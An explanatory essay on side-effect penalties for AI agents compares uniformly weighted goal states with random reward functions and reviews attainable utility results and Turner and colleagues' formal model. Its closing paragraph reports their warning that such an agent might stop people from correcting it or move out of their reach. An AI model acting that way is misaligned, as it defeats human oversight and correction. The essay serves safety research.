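In the room with two vases, a designer could do this by counting one imaginary request for each of the four states and then adding the real requests. Suppose 12 people ask for both vases whole and four ask for only vase 1 whole. Those two states then have weights of 13/20 and 5/20, and the other two have 1/20 each. Breaking either vase gave a deviation of 0.5 at the start, but now breaking vase 1 gives 0.9 and breaking vase 2 gives 0.7. The agent still has some reason to preserve states that nobody has requested.

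This doesn't work as well in a room with ten vases, where 1,024 imaginary requests would far outweigh the 16 real ones. The designer could give the imaginary requests less weight, but most states would still have no real requests at all. To learn much from 16 requests, the agent would have to generalize from features that many states share, such as whether vase 1 is whole, and equal weights were supposed to make such features unnecessary.

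If the designer knows which tasks are likely, a short list of them can replace the states. In *Anticipatory Planning*, Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023) gave a simulated robot 20 to 25 possible tasks in each environment, such as moving block A to the red region. The robot finishes its current task in the way that minimizes the cost of that task plus the expected cost of the next one, which a neural network estimates. This lowered the total cost of a series of tasks by 5% compared with planning each task separately. Letting the robot rearrange the blocks before it received a task lowered the cost by 11%.

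*Courteous Anticipation* (2026) extends this approach to robots that share a space and have different future tasks. In a simulated restaurant with three robots, total cost was 20.5% lower when the robots considered one another's future tasks than when they planned only for the current task, and 6.7% lower than when they looked ahead only to their own tasks.

These figures show the benefit of looking ahead, but not how much of that benefit a uniform distribution would have captured. A list of tasks also protects only what those tasks require. If none of the 25 tasks involves a vase, the robot gains nothing from keeping the vase whole. A uniform distribution over states avoids this kind of omission.

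### Random reward functions

Attainable utility uses reward functions in place of goal states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) drew these uniformly too, giving every state in each function an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The agent's total ability to do well on these functions sets the scale of the penalty. Turner and colleagues reasoned that an agent that can still pursue arbitrary objectives can probably still pursue the right one, even if the right one wasn't drawn.

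They used 30 random reward functions by default but found that five were enough. The earlier box layout helps explain why. Pushing the box into the corner leaves the agent able to reach only 10 of the 60 states it could reach before. The best state under a random reward function has a 5/6 chance of being among the 50 lost. The chance that five such functions all have their best state among the remaining 10 is less than one in 7,000.

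Turner and colleagues tested their attainable utility agent in five gridworlds. It avoided trapping a box, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, returning a rescued vase to its conveyor belt and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. But attainable utility also failed the off-switch test when it penalized only losses, and the vase test when it used the inaction baseline. They therefore attribute their method's advantage to penalizing gains as well as losses and using a different baseline, and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it does the same. The results don't show that random reward functions are better than goal states.

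Drawing reward functions uniformly and drawing goal states uniformly can lead to opposite priorities, even though both seem to assume nothing. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent can stay in any state indefinitely. Given a random reward function, it does best to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. If it can reach $m$ states, that reward averages $m/(m+1)$. The table shows how much each measure falls, before any scaling, as an agent breaks ten vases one after another.

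| Vase broken | Equally likely goal states | Uniformly drawn reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Fifth | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Tenth | 0.001 | 0.167 |

With random reward functions, breaking the first vase hardly matters, because 512 states remain and the best of them is probably almost as good as the best one lost. Breaking the last vase matters most, because it leaves only one state. With equally likely goal states, the penalty instead levels off as more vases break. A designer who has no idea what people will want next still has to choose between these two patterns.

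Random reward functions became impractical in the much larger SafeLife environments. Turner and colleagues expected that an agent would need an extreme amount of experience to learn how well it could do on a reward function drawn uniformly over its possible observations. They therefore relied on a single learned reward function, although a random one cut side effects by 48% on one of the four tasks. They were surprised that using four or eight reward functions did not improve results the way adding functions had in the small gridworlds. The method that worked best in SafeLife was therefore not uniform over states or reward functions.

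Researchers still use uniformly drawn rewards on small boards. In their 2025 water-vat experiments, Tong and colleagues also tested layouts with a person trapped inside a vat. The penalty did harm in these layouts. In one, the vat stood on the agent's shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past in 98.7% of episodes, which freed the person. With the penalty, it did so in only 0.3%.

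Tong and colleagues solved this by adding a term that evaluates the same random reward functions from the person's position, without giving the agent any information about what the person wanted. The agent had learned from its own experience that anyone who enters a vat is stuck there, which limits the reward they can get on almost any function. With both this term and the penalty, the agent freed the person in 99.8% of episodes. The agent could use random rewards to recognize that being trapped is bad, but only when it applied them to the trapped person.

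### When the agent learns its goal later

Equal weights are easier to assess when the best policy is known. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers an agent that starts with only a probability distribution $D$ over its possible reward functions. A person knows the true reward function and reveals it in full at some later step.

If the person has the same probability $p$ of revealing the function at every step, the agent's best policy until then is to maximize

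$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[R(s)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)γ$. The first term is the reward the agent expects from state $s$ according to its current beliefs. In the second, $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy for $R$ would earn from $s$ onwards. The agent should therefore trade off doing well by its present beliefs against being able to do well on whichever function turns out to be the true one. Turner and colleagues describe the future-task reward as approximately a special case, in which each possible function rewards a single state and all are equally likely.

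Preserving value across many goals is then the right policy and not just a rule of thumb, provided that $D$ reflects what the agent should believe. If $D$ is uniform, however, the expected reward is the same in every state, so the first term gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another. The agent would have no task and would only keep its options open until someone told it what to do. When Turner and colleagues apply their result to side effects, they use the task reward in place of the first term, which means the designer already considers some reward functions more likely than others. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the current task as known and applying the uniform distribution only to the next one.

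The formula also suggests a value for the penalty weight. Dividing by $1-p$ gives the second term a weight of $p/(1-p)$, the odds that the agent learns its goal at a given step. If $p$ is 0.01, the weight is about 0.01. Even a weight this small can matter, because $V^*_R$ adds up rewards over the whole future. As $p$ approaches 0, so does the weight, which means that an agent that will probably never learn its true goal should act on its current beliefs. Turner and colleagues say this too, but later in the paper they contradict their formula by writing that the weight grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so that an agent expecting a later correction should be more cautious.

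One of their examples, a driver waiting for a customer, shows how the wrong distribution can lead to a poor choice of where to wait. Suppose the driver works on a street of eleven blocks. If the next customer is equally likely to be on any block, it is best to wait in the middle, which is 2.7 blocks from the customer on average. Now suppose that 80% of customers are at a station on the block at one end, and the rest are spread evenly over the other ten blocks. Waiting in the middle now puts the driver 4.5 blocks from the next customer on average, compared with 1.1 blocks when waiting at the station.

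The driver can still reach every customer from either place, so the wrong distribution only wastes time. The wrong distribution can do more harm when the agent has to give up one thing to keep another, as when it can save only one of two vases. But if one action leaves every goal at least as easy to reach as the alternative does, that action preserves at least as much under any distribution, so a uniform one will do.

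Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in this setting, using two of the earlier gridworlds. They trained one agent with a penalty based on 20 random reward functions and compared it with an agent that had no penalty. Ten steps into the episode, they scored both agents on how much they had earned so far from a new reward function and how well they could pursue it from then on. With a discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250.

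| New reward function | Box gridworld: advantage of the penalized agent | Gridworld with a pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random (average of 1,000) | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that | −2 | −20 |

The penalized agent did better on 78% of the random reward functions in the box gridworld, but on only 49% in the gridworld where the agent could bump into a person. Turner and colleagues did not know why the results differed. One possible reason is that few random reward functions depend much on whether the person is still there. The penalty did prevent the collision, but the gain on an average random function was about 1/400 of the gain on the function that described what the designers wanted. A penalty based on random goals can therefore steer an agent away from harm and still be a very poor measure of how serious the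 harm is.

The result also assumes that the person will reveal the true goal no matter what the agent does. Turner and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people share an environment with the agent. An agent that values its ability to pursue many goals might stop people from correcting it so that it could keep pursuing its current one. It might also wander so far away that people couldn't easily tell it what they wanted.
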